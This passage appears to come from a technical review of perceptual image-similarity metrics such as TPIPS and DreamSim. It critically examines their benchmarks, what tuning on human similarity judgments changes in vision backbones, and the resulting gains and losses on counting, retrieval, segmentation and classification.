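Wang and colleagues replaced the fixed list of aspects with text descriptions. Their metric, TPIPS (Text-Prompted Image Perceptual Similarity), takes two images and a phrase such as "lighting" or "cat pose" and returns a similarity score for that aspect.

To create triplets in which the odd one out depends on the aspect compared, a language model wrote three versions of an image description, varying five to seven properties. Each image was meant to be the odd one out for some of them. For example, one dog might be lying down, another standing in dull light, and a third surrounded by autumn trees. The image generator FLUX.1 then produced the three pictures. Pictures don't always match their descriptions, so GPT-5.2 checked them, removed aspects that did not visibly vary and added others that did.

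Five people judged each aspect by dragging its name onto the image that differed most, or into a "can't tell" box. They also picked the odd one out overall, with no aspect named. The dataset has 24,342 triplets, 257,391 triplet-aspect combinations, and 1,044,495 votes. For the test set, the team dropped any aspect that three or more people marked "can't tell". It kept those aspects in the training set but discarded the "can't tell" votes. The training set has about four votes per combination, so around a fifth of the answers were probably "can't tell", even though GPT-5.2 had cleaned up the aspects that a model proposed.

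TPIPS adapts the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL-Embedding model using LoRA and the softmax loss for odd-one-out choices. One version embeds each image separately with the phrase and scores the pair by the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. The other processes both images together, so it can compare their regions directly. Wang and colleagues designed both versions to be symmetric, so TPIPS accounts for the aspect being compared but not for Tversky's asymmetry.

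The table gives agreement rates on the test triplets, where guessing would score 33.3 percent. The first column of scores covers all questions, and the second covers only the "overall" question.

| Metric | Told the aspect? | All questions | "Overall" only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | no | 46.2% | 53.9% |
| DreamSim | no | 50.5% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | yes | 55.5% | – |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding, untuned | yes | 58.3% | 60.1% |
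| Gemini 3.1 Pro | yes | 58.4% | – |
| TPIPS, images embedded separately | yes | 64.1% | 66.5% |
| TPIPS, images processed together | yes | 64.7% | – |

Even the better version of TPIPS stays below the human consensus of 67.5 percent.

Part of the general-purpose models' shortfall comes from having to rate each pair from 0 to 10. When they instead saw all three images and named the odd one out, Gemini rose to 62.0 percent and GPT-5.4 to 57.6 percent. A version of TPIPS trained to choose from all three images reached 65.0 percent, only 0.3 points above the pairwise version. So once people know which aspect to compare, the third image seems to have little effect on how similar the other two look.

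Wang and colleagues left the part of the network that processes pixels unchanged, because training it did not help. That part evidently already captured lighting, pose and so on, and training changed how the rest of the network used this information. Reweighting the frozen network's internal features, in the style of LPIPS, was not enough. It reached 45.6 percent agreement, compared with 63.8 percent when they also adapted the network. Qwen learned from text as well as images, so these results are weak evidence of how much information a self-supervised backbone contains.

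SteerViT, which adds text input to DINOv2, is the closest to a self-supervised model among the models tested. It scored 51.4 percent, barely more than DreamSim, which receives no text. In a separate retrieval test on 48 synthetic images, plain DINOv2 was better than CLIP at finding images of the same object (13.5 against 9.4 on a 100-point scale) but worse at finding images in the same artistic style (6.8 against 13.1). Both scored so low that these differences are only suggestive.

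TPIPS does not fully separate aspects. When set to compare the number of objects, it rated a picture of two ducks as more similar to other pairs of ducks than to pairs of other things. It also has the same blind spots as the models that proposed the aspects, and its images came from descriptions that favour attractive pictures.

### What DreamSim's score corresponds to

DreamSim gives the same answer to every question about a triplet, so it was bound to fail often on a dataset built so that the right answer changes with the aspect. The "overall" question makes up about a tenth of the test. On the other questions, which each name an aspect, DreamSim matches human judgments roughly 49 percent of the time, compared with about 64 percent for the version of TPIPS that embeds images separately.

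On the "overall" question, the two models score 1.4 points apart, which is close to a tie given that each score has a standard error of 0.7 points. DreamSim has about a thirtieth as many weights and had never trained on FLUX images or odd-one-out questions, so it has learned something close to what people do when nobody tells them what to compare. The unanimity filter had removed most triplets with conflicting aspects from NIGHTS, but DreamSim did about as well on such triplets as a model trained on a large number of them.

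Wang and colleagues did not test DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP without the NIGHTS training, so the 65.1 percent may partly reflect the backbones rather than the human judgments. They also report only one average over all named aspects, so it is unclear whether DreamSim's overall judgment follows colour, pose or something else most closely.

A second test suggests that naming an aspect matters for some kinds of images more than others. Wang and colleagues collected 2AFC judgments on the output of 17 image-processing programs, asking which of two results was closer to a reference in a given respect. On views of a scene reconstructed from other angles, LPIPS, DreamSim and TPIPS each agreed with people about 97 percent of the time. A poor reconstruction probably looks worse in every respect, so the aspect makes no difference. On edited photographs, where one program may preserve the lighting and another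 the background, DreamSim scored 63.7 percent and TPIPS 72.5 percent. Across all four kinds of output, DreamSim scored 72.9 percent, close to the 73.7 percent scored by GPT-5.4, which was given the aspect.

### Adding a context image

An image can also indicate which aspect to compare. Born and colleagues used a dataset in which people saw a central photograph surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. They turned each answer into six odd-one-out triplets, each made up of the two chosen images and one of the six rejected ones, which counted as the odd one out. The central photograph served as context. After removing triplets with two images of the same category, they had about 1 million for training and 125,710 for testing.

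They kept each backbone frozen and fitted two additions. The first was a linear transform, the same for every triplet. The second was a small network that turned the embedding of the context image into a matrix $A_c$, and the similarity of images $i$ and $j$ became

$$s_{ij \mid c} = \tilde{x}_i^\top A_c\, \tilde{x}_j$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is an image's transformed embedding. This extends the idea of context weights, because $A_c$ can stretch or shrink any direction in the space instead of only fixed dimensions. The table gives agreement rates.

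| Backbone | Unchanged | With linear transform | With context as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| DINOv2 after AligNet | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| SigLIP after AligNet | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| ImageNet classifier | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| ImageNet classifier after AligNet | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

The statistical analysis implies 67.1 percent rather than 65.7 for unaligned DINOv2 with context, so AligNet's advantage there may be smaller than the table shows. With either figure, the context image added 6.7 to 10 points for every backbone, far more than AligNet added to a DINOv2 that already had a linear transform, so training on human judgments and supplying context correct different problems.

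The size of the context effect is hard to interpret, because nobody in this dataset chose an odd one out. In the deer example, the participant picked the dog and the horse-drawn cart as most like the deer, and the canoe became the odd one out because it was left over. The central photograph was the reference for that choice, so a model that isn't given it lacks the information that decided the answer. An ordinary metric could have used the reference without any change to its weights, by picking the image furthest from the deer. Born and colleagues did not include that comparison, so the gain may come from having access to the reference rather than from a representation that adapts to context. They acknowledge a related problem, that two images similar to a third need not be similar to each other. Each answer also came from a single person.

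### The case for a single score

Defenders of a single score can accept that similarity depends on the question and still argue that people share a default answer when no aspect is named. Medin and colleagues note that different people's similarity ratings agree fairly well, which would be surprising if similarity meant nothing until an aspect was specified. They also argue that an overall judgment is useful because it combines many properties. If two snakes are alike in many ways, a person can guess that both are dangerous, whereas a match in one property supports few such guesses. A single score also takes less storage, because a search engine using TPIPS would need a separate set of vectors for every aspect.

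Critics can argue that participants agree partly because researchers choose images that vary in ways the researchers find natural, and participants notice the same things. NIGHTS is open to this objection because the three images in each triplet always show the same category, and the dataset keeps only triplets with unanimous answers.

*AlignFace* (Huang, Zhang and Lim, 2026) allows a more direct comparison, using faces, which NIGHTS almost entirely lacks. It has 480 triplets, each with a photograph of a face and two edited versions of it. In one experiment, 78 people chose the version more similar to the original. In another, 611 people made the choice for one of 20 named attributes, such as lip colour or jaw width. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.60 for overall similarity and ranged from 0.46 (distance between the pupils) to 0.74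 (hair length) for the attributes. It was lower for 13 of the 20 attributes than for overall similarity, so telling people what to compare did not generally make them agree more.

Participants took a median of 23 minutes to make 120 overall choices, or up to 12 seconds each, so these were not necessarily snap judgments. The study therefore supports the idea that people share a default way of comparing images, but not the stronger claim by Fu and colleagues that such judgments are automatic. Researchers could use the votes that Wang and colleagues collected to check whether people agree more on the "overall" question than on named aspects for other kinds of image.

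Huang and colleagues also trained a metric on the face judgments that scores each attribute and then combines the scores. It agreed with people 6.6 percentage points more often than DreamSim and 14.5 points more often than DINOv2. The gap with DreamSim was not statistically significant (p = 0.20), but the test was small. The published differences are consistent with scores of 53 out of 61 for the new metric, 61 out of 76 for DreamSim and 55 out of 76 for DINOv2. DreamSim's lead over DINOv2 would then be six triplets, too few to show that its training on pictures of dogs and dishes carries over to faces.

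The default also varied with the viewer. Huang and colleagues compared how White and Asian participants judged faces of their own group and of the other. Hair length had more influence on judgments of own-group faces than of other-group faces (0.20 against 0.07 on their scale), while skin texture had more influence on judgments of other-group faces (0.08 against 0.02). A metric with one set of weights can match only one of these patterns, or an average of the two.

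## Which image properties the trained metric responds to

An agreement rate shows how often DreamSim picks the image that people pick, but not whether colour, pose or something else decided the choice. Fu and colleagues investigated this by altering images, comparing DreamSim's choices with simple measures such as colour histograms, asking people to judge its search results, and reconstructing images from its embeddings. Only the reconstructions include the untuned combination of DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP, so the other tests can't separate the effect of the human votes from that of combining three backbones.

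### Altering the images

Fu and colleagues altered one property of the NIGHTS triplets at a time and counted how often DreamSim made the same choice as before. If an alteration removed everything the choice depended on, the choices before and after would match about half the time.

To test orientation, they mirrored only the reference image. To test colour and shading, they converted the images to LAB, which stores lightness in one channel and colour in two others, and discarded either the lightness or the colour. They also reduced the images to line drawings, which removed both. To remove structure, they used a texture-synthesis method that keeps an image's textures but not their arrangement. They also replaced either the foreground or the background with random noise, which leaves the outline visible.

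Mirroring the reference changed the fewest choices, while removing colour, shading or structure changed more. Noise in the foreground changed more choices than noise in the background.

Fu and colleagues note that these results measure DreamSim's consistency with itself, and that people may be more or less sensitive to the same changes. No one judged the altered triplets. Suppose the reference is a car facing left, and the candidates are a similar car facing left and another facing right. A person who judges by direction would switch candidates when the reference is mirrored. A metric that rarely switches may therefore give direction too little weight, so its stability is not necessarily a strength.

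DreamSim may make the same choice after a property is removed even if that property has a strong influence. The unanimity filter favours triplets in which one candidate is more similar in nearly every respect, so pose and shape will often support the same choice once colour is removed. The noise-filled images are also unlike anything in the training data, so DreamSim may be responding to the noise itself.

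Huang and colleagues estimated how strongly each facial attribute, such as jaw width, influenced overall similarity for people and for a metric, using their own metric rather than DreamSim. The two sets of estimates were highly correlated.

The difference between foreground and background also appears in real photographs. *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (Wickrema, Leary and colleagues, 2025) used a segmentation program to separate the two in about 500 ImageNet photographs, with the results checked by hand. It then applied ten kinds of damage, including blur, pixelation and colour shifts, to one part or the other. Damage to the foreground lowered DreamSim's similarity score more than damage to the background. SSIM, LPIPS and PSNR (which is based on mean squared error) responded mainly to the size of the damaged area.

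Wickrema and colleagues also trimmed up to 10 pixels from every edge of about 2,000 photographs, a change people would hardly notice. DreamSim's score changed least, while SSIM and PSNR dropped sharply. But DreamSim shrinks images to 224 pixels across, so trimming 5 pixels from a 500-pixel photograph amounts to only about 2 pixels in the image it embeds. DINO might well tolerate trimming too, because it learns by matching crops of the same image. The study didn't test an untuned backbone or collect human ratings of the damaged photographs.

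DreamSim also did well on textures, where a pixel-by-pixel match is impossible. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) compared 10,000 pairs of crops from original textures with pairs made up of an original crop and a synthetic imitation. DreamSim rated the two original crops as the closest pair more consistently than LPIPS or DISTS. This comparison also left out the untuned backbones.

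### Comparing choices with simple measures

Some properties, such as what an image shows, are hard to remove. Fu and colleagues therefore drew 10,000 random triplets from COCO, a collection of photographs with labelled regions, and checked how often each metric chose the same candidate as a simple measure did. For colour, they counted the share of pixels in each of 32 brightness ranges per colour channel and compared two images by histogram intersection:

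$$I(a,b) = \sum_k \min\bigl(h_a(k),\, h_b(k)\bigr)$$

$h_a(k)$ is the share of image $a$ that falls in range $k$. If one image is half dark and half bright and another is 80 percent dark and 20 percent bright, the intersection is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. Two images with identical histograms would score 1, even if their colours were in different places.

The team compared content by how much of each image the labelled categories covered. COCO divides these categories into "things" (countable objects such as dogs and chairs) and "stuff" (regions such as grass, sky and road). The table gives the percentage of triplets on which a metric's choice matched the measure's, where chance is 50%.

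| Measure | DreamSim | DINO | OpenCLIP | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, entire image | 58.4 | 55.8 | 54.1 | 65.3 |
| Colour, foreground | 58.3 | 53.7 | 51.2 | 60.5 |
| Colour, background | 58.7 | 57.2 | 55.5 | 64.7 |
| Countable objects | 58.7 | 58.3 | 55.1 | 53.8 |
| Background regions | 59.5 | 58.8 | 57.9 | 61.3 |
| Area covered by people | 55.3 | 52.6 | 55.2 | 53.8 |
| Depth | 54.2 | 53.6 | 53.3 | 55.8 |

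All of these figures are fairly close to chance. If a metric followed the colour histogram on some triplets and chose at random on the rest, DreamSim's 58.4 percent would mean that it followed the histogram on about 17 percent of triplets. The same calculation gives 12 percent for DINO, 8 percent for OpenCLIP and 31 percent for LPIPS. With 10,000 triplets, the margin of error on the difference between two metrics is at most about 1.4 percentage points.

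Fu and colleagues say that DreamSim focuses more on foreground objects than older perceptual metrics do, without neglecting colour and layout as modern embeddings do. The claim about colour holds, since DreamSim's choices match the colour histogram 2.6 points more often than DINO's and 4.3 points more often than OpenCLIP's. The difference from DINO is larger in the foreground (4.6 points) than in the background (1.5 points).

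The table supports the claim about foreground objects when DreamSim is compared with LPIPS. LPIPS agrees with the measure for background regions 7.5 points more often than with the measure for countable objects, while for DreamSim the difference is only 0.8 points. The difference for DINO is 0.5 points, so the table gives no sign that DreamSim favours objects over background more than DINO does. DreamSim agrees with both measures slightly more often than DINO does, by 0.4 points for objects and 0.7 for background, but both gaps are within the margin of error. Fu and colleagues nevertheless write that the other models are comparatively more sensitive to background regions. The table includes no direct test of layout. Depth is the closest measure, and on it DreamSim and DINO are 0.6 points apart.

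DreamSim's figure for people is 2.7 points above DINO's but nearly the same as OpenCLIP's. NIGHTS contains almost no people, so this sensitivity probably comes from DreamSim's OpenCLIP component. The same check isn't possible for colour because the table omits the untuned combination. Combining several embeddings might raise agreement with the colour histogram even without training on human votes.

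A metric can also agree with the colour histogram without using colour. Photographs of surfers tend to be largely blue because they show the sea, so a metric that responds only to surfers would often agree with the histogram. The alteration tests avoid this problem, and they suggest that colour directly affects DreamSim's choices.

Fu and colleagues repeated the colour, brightness and depth comparisons on NIGHTS. DreamSim matched the foreground colour measure on 71.7 percent of triplets and DINO on 70.0 percent. For background colour, DreamSim matched on 65.4 percent and DINO on 66.2 percent. Every metric except LPIPS matched colour more often than on COCO, probably because the three images in a NIGHTS triplet show the same category and differ mainly in appearance. The paper reports that agreement on depth was also higher, but its depth figures for NIGHTS and COCO are identical for all five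 metrics tested, so one set is probably a copying error.

Attention maps, which estimate how much each part of an image contributes to the result, support the claim about foreground objects more clearly. After tuning, the DINO part of DreamSim attended to a fish's entire body and less to scattered patches of background. However, every example comparing DINO before and after tuning is a case where DreamSim agreed with people and untuned DINO didn't. These examples help explain how tuning corrected those mistakes, but they don't show how typical the change is.

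### Which search results people prefer

Fu and colleagues also tested the metrics on image retrieval. DreamSim, DINO, OpenCLIP, LPIPS and DISTS each retrieved the ten images nearest to a query image from a collection of 30,000. People then saw the query above five results, one from each metric, and picked the most similar. If the metrics were equally good, each would get about 20 percent of the choices.

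On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet categories, people chose DreamSim's result 36.8 percent of the time, OpenCLIP's 28.7 percent and DINO's 19.5 percent. LPIPS and DISTS together received the remaining 15 percent. On COCO photographs, DreamSim led with 33.6 percent and DINO came second with 28.1 percent. OpenCLIP's better result on ImageNet-R makes sense, since training on captions places a drawing of a dog near a photograph of one.

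The reported payment of $40.50 would buy about 3,240 choices. If these were split evenly between the two collections, the margin of error on a gap between two metrics would be about 4 points. The actual margin would be somewhat larger because each of the study's 200 query images appeared with ten different sets of results. DreamSim's leads of 8.1 and 5.5 points are probably real. They show that what DreamSim learned from generated pictures carries over to photographs and drawings, but some of the lead could come from combining backbones.

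Responding to colour has a drawback in the more difficult task of matching photographs with hand drawings. In the Sketchy database, which pairs the two, DreamSim was best at finding the drawing for a given photograph, with a recall of 0.32 among the first ten results, compared with 0.20 for OpenCLIP. When the query was a drawing, it did only about as well as OpenCLIP. DINO, LPIPS and DISTS tended to return photographs with white or grey backgrounds, matching the paper instead of the subject, and DreamSim sometimes made the same mistake.

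### Reconstructing an image from its embedding

Another way to study a distance metric is to find images that it scores as nearly identical. Fu and colleagues started with random pixels and repeatedly adjusted them to bring the image's embedding closer to that of a target photograph. If the result has the wrong colours, colour can't have contributed much to the distance.

They generated images to match an embedding in three ways. The simplest method constrained the pixels only through the embedding. The second, deep image prior, adjusted the weights of an untrained network that generates the image, because such networks tend to produce smooth, natural-looking shapes. The third used the distance to steer a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. This model had been trained on ImageNet and could supply realistic detail by itself.

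DreamSim's reconstructions were closer to the target in colour and shape than those from DINO or OpenCLIP, and the ones made with deep image prior also kept more of the layout. DreamSim's reconstructions were also better than those from the same backbones combined without tuning, which suggests that the human votes made a difference. This evidence is a few example pictures, with no scores or human ratings.

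Reconstruction also doesn't show whether the untuned embedding lacked a property or merely gave it little weight. A property encoded with little weight only weakly affects the pixels, so the procedure may stop before restoring it.

### New information or new weights?

Training on human votes might change the weight given to information already in the final embedding, preserve details that earlier layers encode and later layers lose, or make the network compute a property that no layer encoded before. It can't add facts about an image that the pixels don't contain, because the network computes its embedding from the pixels.

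*IRIS* (2026) shows that encoding a property differs from giving it weight. When vision transformers processed striped patterns at different angles, a linear model could read the angle from every layer tested with a score above 95 percent, even in layers where the angle no longer dominated the similarity between patterns.

Testing the same backbone before and after tuning gives the most direct evidence of what human votes change. A linear classifier learns its own weight for every number in an embedding, so reweighting the embedding should barely change its accuracy. A nearest-neighbour classifier copies the answer from the closest images, so it depends directly on how the embedding is weighted. Sundaram and colleagues tuned five backbones and the DreamSim combination on NIGHTS and ran both kinds of test. On simple rendered scenes, tuning improved nearest-neighbour counting of objects for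 all six models but lowered the accuracy of linear classifiers for five of them. This is what one would expect if tuning mainly reweighted information about the number of objects. The comparison isn't exact, because the nearest-neighbour test measured the size of the errors and the linear test counted only exact answers.

By contrast, tuning made linear classifiers better at locating shapes in dSprites, a dataset of simple shape images. Accuracy rose by 13 to 22 percentage points across all six models, for example from 63.8 to 81.5 percent with DINO. Accuracy on the shape's orientation rose by 5 to 10 points. Reweighting the final embedding can't explain gains this large, because the classifier was already free to choose its own weights. The tuning must have made position easier for a linear classifier to extract from that embedding.

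The extra information probably comes from earlier layers. Igali and Shamoi measured how closely the arrangement of colours at each layer of eleven networks matched human colour naming. The match weakened towards the output in all except the two MAE models. The results on NIGHTS fit this pattern. The small added network, which can use only the final embedding, achieved about two thirds of LoRA's improvement for MAE, but only 24 to 39 percent for DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP.

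Brain recordings offer indirect support. *Deep Models, Shallow Alignment* (2026) found that adding a linear transform helped only slightly when matching recordings to final-layer embeddings, but helped a lot with intermediate layers. Accuracy rose most with a ResNet-50, from 28.8 to 67.7 percent.

Other results suggest that untuned embeddings often contain much of the information people use to judge similarity. In *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity* (2020), a linear transform of frozen embeddings raised agreement with human judgments on pictures of birds from 67.8 to 90.3 percent. Weighting each dimension separately was too restrictive, so reweighting has to include combining and rotating dimensions.

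A flexible transform can also greatly change the distances in an embedding, as *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) found for some networks after fitting a full matrix to THINGS choices. For these networks, fitting often failed to identify which model had generated a set of simulated choices. A good score after such a fit shows that the embedding contains useful information, but not that its original distances resembled human judgments.

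Two other comparisons have more serious limits. Mahner and colleagues found that AligNet training raised average agreement on THINGS from 48.0 to 57.9 percent across nine models, but their analysis doesn't show whether the gain came from new information or from reweighting existing information. In *Beyond Object-Level Alignment*, Kamitani (2026) could read all 15 tested image properties from DreamSim with a linear model but only 3 from DINOv2, and the two models have different backbones.

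Tuning on NIGHTS seems to reweight some properties, such as number, and to make others, such as position, more available in the final embedding. None of these experiments shows that the tuned network responds to a property that was absent from every layer of the original. The human votes contain little information by themselves, since the 15,941 yes-or-no training labels would fit in about two kilobytes, but together with the images they can still lead to large changes in a network.

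Researchers could separate the explanations by tuning one backbone and testing it before and after on images that differ in a single property, such as a car's colour or the direction it faces. At each layer, they would measure how accurately a linear classifier reads the property and how far changing the property moves the embedding. If tuning only reweights existing features, the distances would change but the classifier's accuracy at the final layer would not. If tuning preserves information from earlier layers, that accuracy would rise, but no higher than at the best layer of the original network. Accuracy clearly above that level would be evidence of a newly computed property. Researchers could also tune a second copy on the same triplets, labelled with the untuned model's choices, to show how much of the change depends on the human votes. People would need to judge the test images to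 show whether the new weights are closer to human ones.

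## What the training changes on other vision tasks

Engineers can use a tuned backbone for the same tasks as the original, such as classifying photographs, outlining objects or searching a collection. Its results on those tasks show what training on human judgments changed besides how often the model agrees with people.

Sundaram and colleagues tested DINO, DINOv2, CLIP, OpenCLIP, SynCLR (a model trained only on computer-generated images) and DreamSim's combination of three backbones. They tuned each one on 13,900 NIGHTS triplets with DreamSim's hinge loss and LoRA, froze it, and gave the tuned and untuned versions the same tests. Comparing each backbone with its own untuned version removes differences in size, architecture and pretraining, which affect most comparisons between DreamSim and other models. But this comparison alone doesn't separate the effect of seeing the NIGHTS images from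 the effect of learning from people's judgments of them.

### Counting, clothes and labelled examples

In the counting test, the researchers estimated the number of objects in an image from its nearest neighbours in a set with known counts. They used Clevr-Count, whose rendered scenes contain three to ten simple shapes, and FSC147 and CARPK, where counts run into the tens and hundreds. In the clothing test, which used DeepFashion2, they searched 21,438 images for the garment in each of 10,990 shoppers' photographs. The table gives the average counting error on Clevr-Count and the share of shoppers' photographs whose nearest match showed the right garment.

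| Backbone | Counting error, untuned → tuned | Right garment first, untuned → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 1.25 → 1.08 | 8.0% → 11.7% |
| DINOv2 | 1.18 → 0.84 | 6.0% → 9.0% |
| CLIP | 1.09 → 0.81 | 4.6% → 8.6% |
| OpenCLIP | 0.97 → 0.80 | 14.9% → 16.9% |
| SynCLR | 1.05 → 0.98 | 4.9% → 8.4% |
| DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP combined | 1.10 → 0.83 | 13.5% → 23.4% |

Tuning lowered the average counting error in all 18 pairs of model and dataset, across three datasets. A second error measure, computed from the same predictions, improved in 17 of the 18. The gains varied widely. On Clevr-Count, always answering "six" would give an average error of 2 if the counts were evenly spread, so a drop from 1.18 to 0.84 is a real improvement. On CARPK, the tuned models were still off by about 50 objects per image, and tuning reduced the error of CLIP and DINOv2 by less than half an object.

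Linear classifiers mostly got worse at the same counting task, with the largest drop for SynCLR (from 90.9 to 81.7 percent). The researchers also trained a small network on top of the final layer of each of two convolutional networks, leaving the backbones unchanged. Clevr-Count errors dropped there too, by half for a ResNet-50, so much of the counting gain doesn't require changing the backbone.

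All six models improved on clothing. Tuning added 2 to 4 points for the single backbones and nearly 10 for the combination. The combination did worse than OpenCLIP alone before tuning and much better after it. On NIGHTS, by contrast, combining the tuned backbones added only 0.7 points. DreamSim's lead in retrieval therefore comes partly from an interaction between the human data and the mix of backbones. *Continual Concept Personalization in Diffusion Models via Residual-Space Adaptation* (2026) sorted images of 101 specific concepts into clusters, and DreamSim placed 95.6 percent correctly, compared with 93.9 percent for CLIP. DreamSim has three tuned backbones and CLIP is a single untuned one, so the 1.7-point difference could come from either the tuning or the combination.

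Sundaram and colleagues also used the backbones to choose examples for OpenFlamingo, a vision-language model. For each test image, the backbone retrieved the three nearest labelled images, which OpenFlamingo received with their labels before classifying the test image. The four datasets were house numbers, frames from a 3D game environment, retina scans and the horizontal position of a simple shape. OpenFlamingo was more accurate with examples retrieved by the tuned backbones, and so was a second model, IDEFICS2. However, tuning made linear classifiers trained directly on the embeddings worse on the game frames for five of the six models and on the retina scans for four. OpenFlamingo may partly be copying the label of a similar example, which would make this another nearest-neighbour test. The NIGHTS loss adjusts which images lie closest together, and counting, clothing search and example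 retrieval all depend on this.

### Passing an image's judgment to its patches

Outlining objects and estimating depth require a vector for each region of the image, and people judged only whole images. Sundaram and colleagues therefore tuned separate versions of DINO and DINOv2 for these tasks. They averaged an image's patch vectors into one vector $\bar p$, joined it to the class token, and applied the same hinge loss $L$ to the cosine distance between the joined vectors. With $n$ patches, the effect of changing any one patch vector $p_i$ is

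$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p_i} = \frac{1}{n}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \bar p}$$

Every patch in an image receives the same training signal, whether it shows a dog or the wall behind it. The human answer doesn't record which region decided it. The patch embeddings change differently only because the network computes each one from different content.

The researchers then froze the network and trained a single linear layer to label each region (semantic segmentation). The table shows the mean intersection over union, which is the overlap between the predicted and true regions for each category divided by the area they cover together, averaged over categories. DINOv2's pretraining data included the last three datasets.

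| Dataset | DINO, untuned → tuned | DINOv2, untuned → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | 81.0 → 81.6 | 75.9 → 76.1 |
| DAVIS 2017 | 80.9 → 81.8 | 79.4 → 81.0 |
| Pascal VOC | 72.9 → 74.5 | 68.6 → 63.5 |
| ADE20k | 34.2 → 39.1 | 44.1 → 41.8 |
| Cityscapes | 56.2 → 57.3 | 53.5 → 52.8 |

Tuning helped in 16 of 20 comparisons when pixel accuracy, the share of pixels labelled correctly, is counted alongside the overlap score. DINOv2 accounted for all four declines, which were on datasets from its pretraining collection. Sundaram and colleagues suggest that tuning on other images moved the network away from data it already handled well. On ADE20k, DINOv2's pixel accuracy rose from 64.5 to 70.0 percent while its overlap score fell. This would happen if the tuned model did better on large regions such as walls and sky and worse on small or rare objects.

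Untuned DINOv2 scored below the older DINO on four of the five datasets. This is surprising because DINOv2's pretraining includes an objective for individual patches, and it suggests that the linear layer's training was too short to make full use of the DINOv2 features. Some of the differences in the table may reflect how quickly that layer learned.

Depth estimation results were similarly split. Tuning improved results in 27 of 36 comparisons, 17 of 18 for DINO and 10 of 18 for DINOv2. The paper's text reports a gain for DINO on every measure, but DINO's relative error on the indoor dataset NYUv2 rose from 3.52 to 3.76. Most changes were small, and the best model estimated depth within a factor of 1.25 of the true value for only 44.5 percent of NYUv2 pixels. In a separate test on driving scenes, where a linear classifier used the class token to predict distance, tuning lowered accuracy for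 five of the six models.

### Classifying photographs gets worse

Sundaram and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on VTAB, a standard collection of 19 classification datasets. On the seven datasets of natural images, tuning lowered accuracy in 35 of 42 comparisons. Five of the seven improvements were on house numbers and two were on Caltech101, a set of everyday objects. On the other five datasets, accuracy fell in all 30 comparisons, by 3.3 points on average. The table shows three of them.

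| Backbone | Pet breeds | Flowers | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 93.1% → 91.0% | 96.7% → 93.2% | 74.8% → 69.7% |
| DINOv2 | 95.9% → 89.7% | 99.7% → 97.9% | 81.9% → 77.0% |
| CLIP | 87.6% → 85.5% | 95.5% → 93.4% | 80.6% → 78.1% |
| OpenCLIP | 90.4% → 83.7% | 97.0% → 93.5% | 82.3% → 76.6% |
| SynCLR | 92.9% → 90.5% | 98.8% → 95.9% | 81.4% → 75.7% |
| Combined | 94.4% → 91.9% | 98.8% → 96.4% | 83.9% → 82.5% |

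Some of these drops look small only because the untuned models were nearly perfect. DINO's error rate on flowers doubled, from 3.3 to 6.8 percent, and DINOv2's on pet breeds rose from 4.1 to 10.3 percent.

The performance losses get less attention than the gains. The abstract of Sundaram and colleagues' preprint doesn't mention them, though the conference version does. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) describes the study by its results on counting, instance retrieval and segmentation.

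On their project page, Sundaram and colleagues suggest that NIGHTS training makes it harder to tell apart categories that look alike. Two breeds of terrier in the same pose look very similar, so a model that gives more weight to pose and colour will place them closer together. This explanation fits the results for pets and flowers, but it fits scenes less well, because the average loss was largest there (4.2 points) even though many scene categories look quite different from one another. Unfamiliar subjects don't explain the losses, since NIGHTS includes flowers and scenes.

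A broader explanation is that training on NIGHTS triplets never rewards the network for keeping categories apart, and this tuning had no extra loss term to preserve what pretraining had learned. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) speculates, from experiments on adversarially attacked images, that tuning on NIGHTS lets a model rely on a few task-specific features. That would also hurt classification, which needs many features.

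The gLocal transform and AligNet include loss terms meant to preserve what the pretrained model learned, and both improved few-shot classification. But they were also trained on human judgments of high-level similarity, so comparing them with NIGHTS tuning can't separate the effect of those terms from the effect of the kind of judgment.

Results on VTAB's other datasets were mixed. Accuracy on satellite and medical images mostly changed by two points or less. Besides the gains on shape position and orientation already described, tuning made all six models better at judging the angle from which a toy was photographed.

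In a test of different training lengths, clothing retrieval improved quickly, then declined after about 1,000 steps, though it stayed above the untuned level. At 16 triplets per step, 1,000 steps is little more than one pass through the data. For their main results, Sundaram and colleagues trained for eight passes and kept the version with the lowest loss on the NIGHTS validation triplets. The version that best matches human judgments may therefore be past the point where it is most useful for other tasks.

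### Swapping the training data

Further training might improve a backbone whatever the data. To test this, Sundaram and colleagues repeated the tuning with the same settings on 13,900 triplets from each of three other sources. BAPPS and THINGS supplied human judgments of distorted image patches and everyday objects, respectively. For the third set, they drew two ImageNet photographs from one category and one from another, and labelled the two from the same category as the more similar pair without using human similarity judgments.

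Training on NIGHTS gave the largest gains on counting and clothing retrieval. BAPPS and ImageNet triplets made almost no difference, and THINGS made the results worse overall. NIGHTS also did best on segmentation and depth, where the other datasets often made DINO worse than it was untuned. On a subset of VTAB, however, untuned DINO beat all the tuned versions except on judging a toy's pose, and BAPPS or ImageNet triplets often lowered performance less than NIGHTS did.

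Sundaram and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from mid-level variation. They say that BAPPS varies only in low-level distortions and THINGS only in meaning, while NIGHTS varies in style, pose, colour and object count, which also matter for many vision tasks. Other evidence also suggests that training on one level of similarity has little effect on another. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested their AligNet models, trained on high-level similarity, on BAPPS and found that performance changed very little, with slight gains for most models. However, they computed the similarity judgments from the first five layers, while their training targets much later ones.

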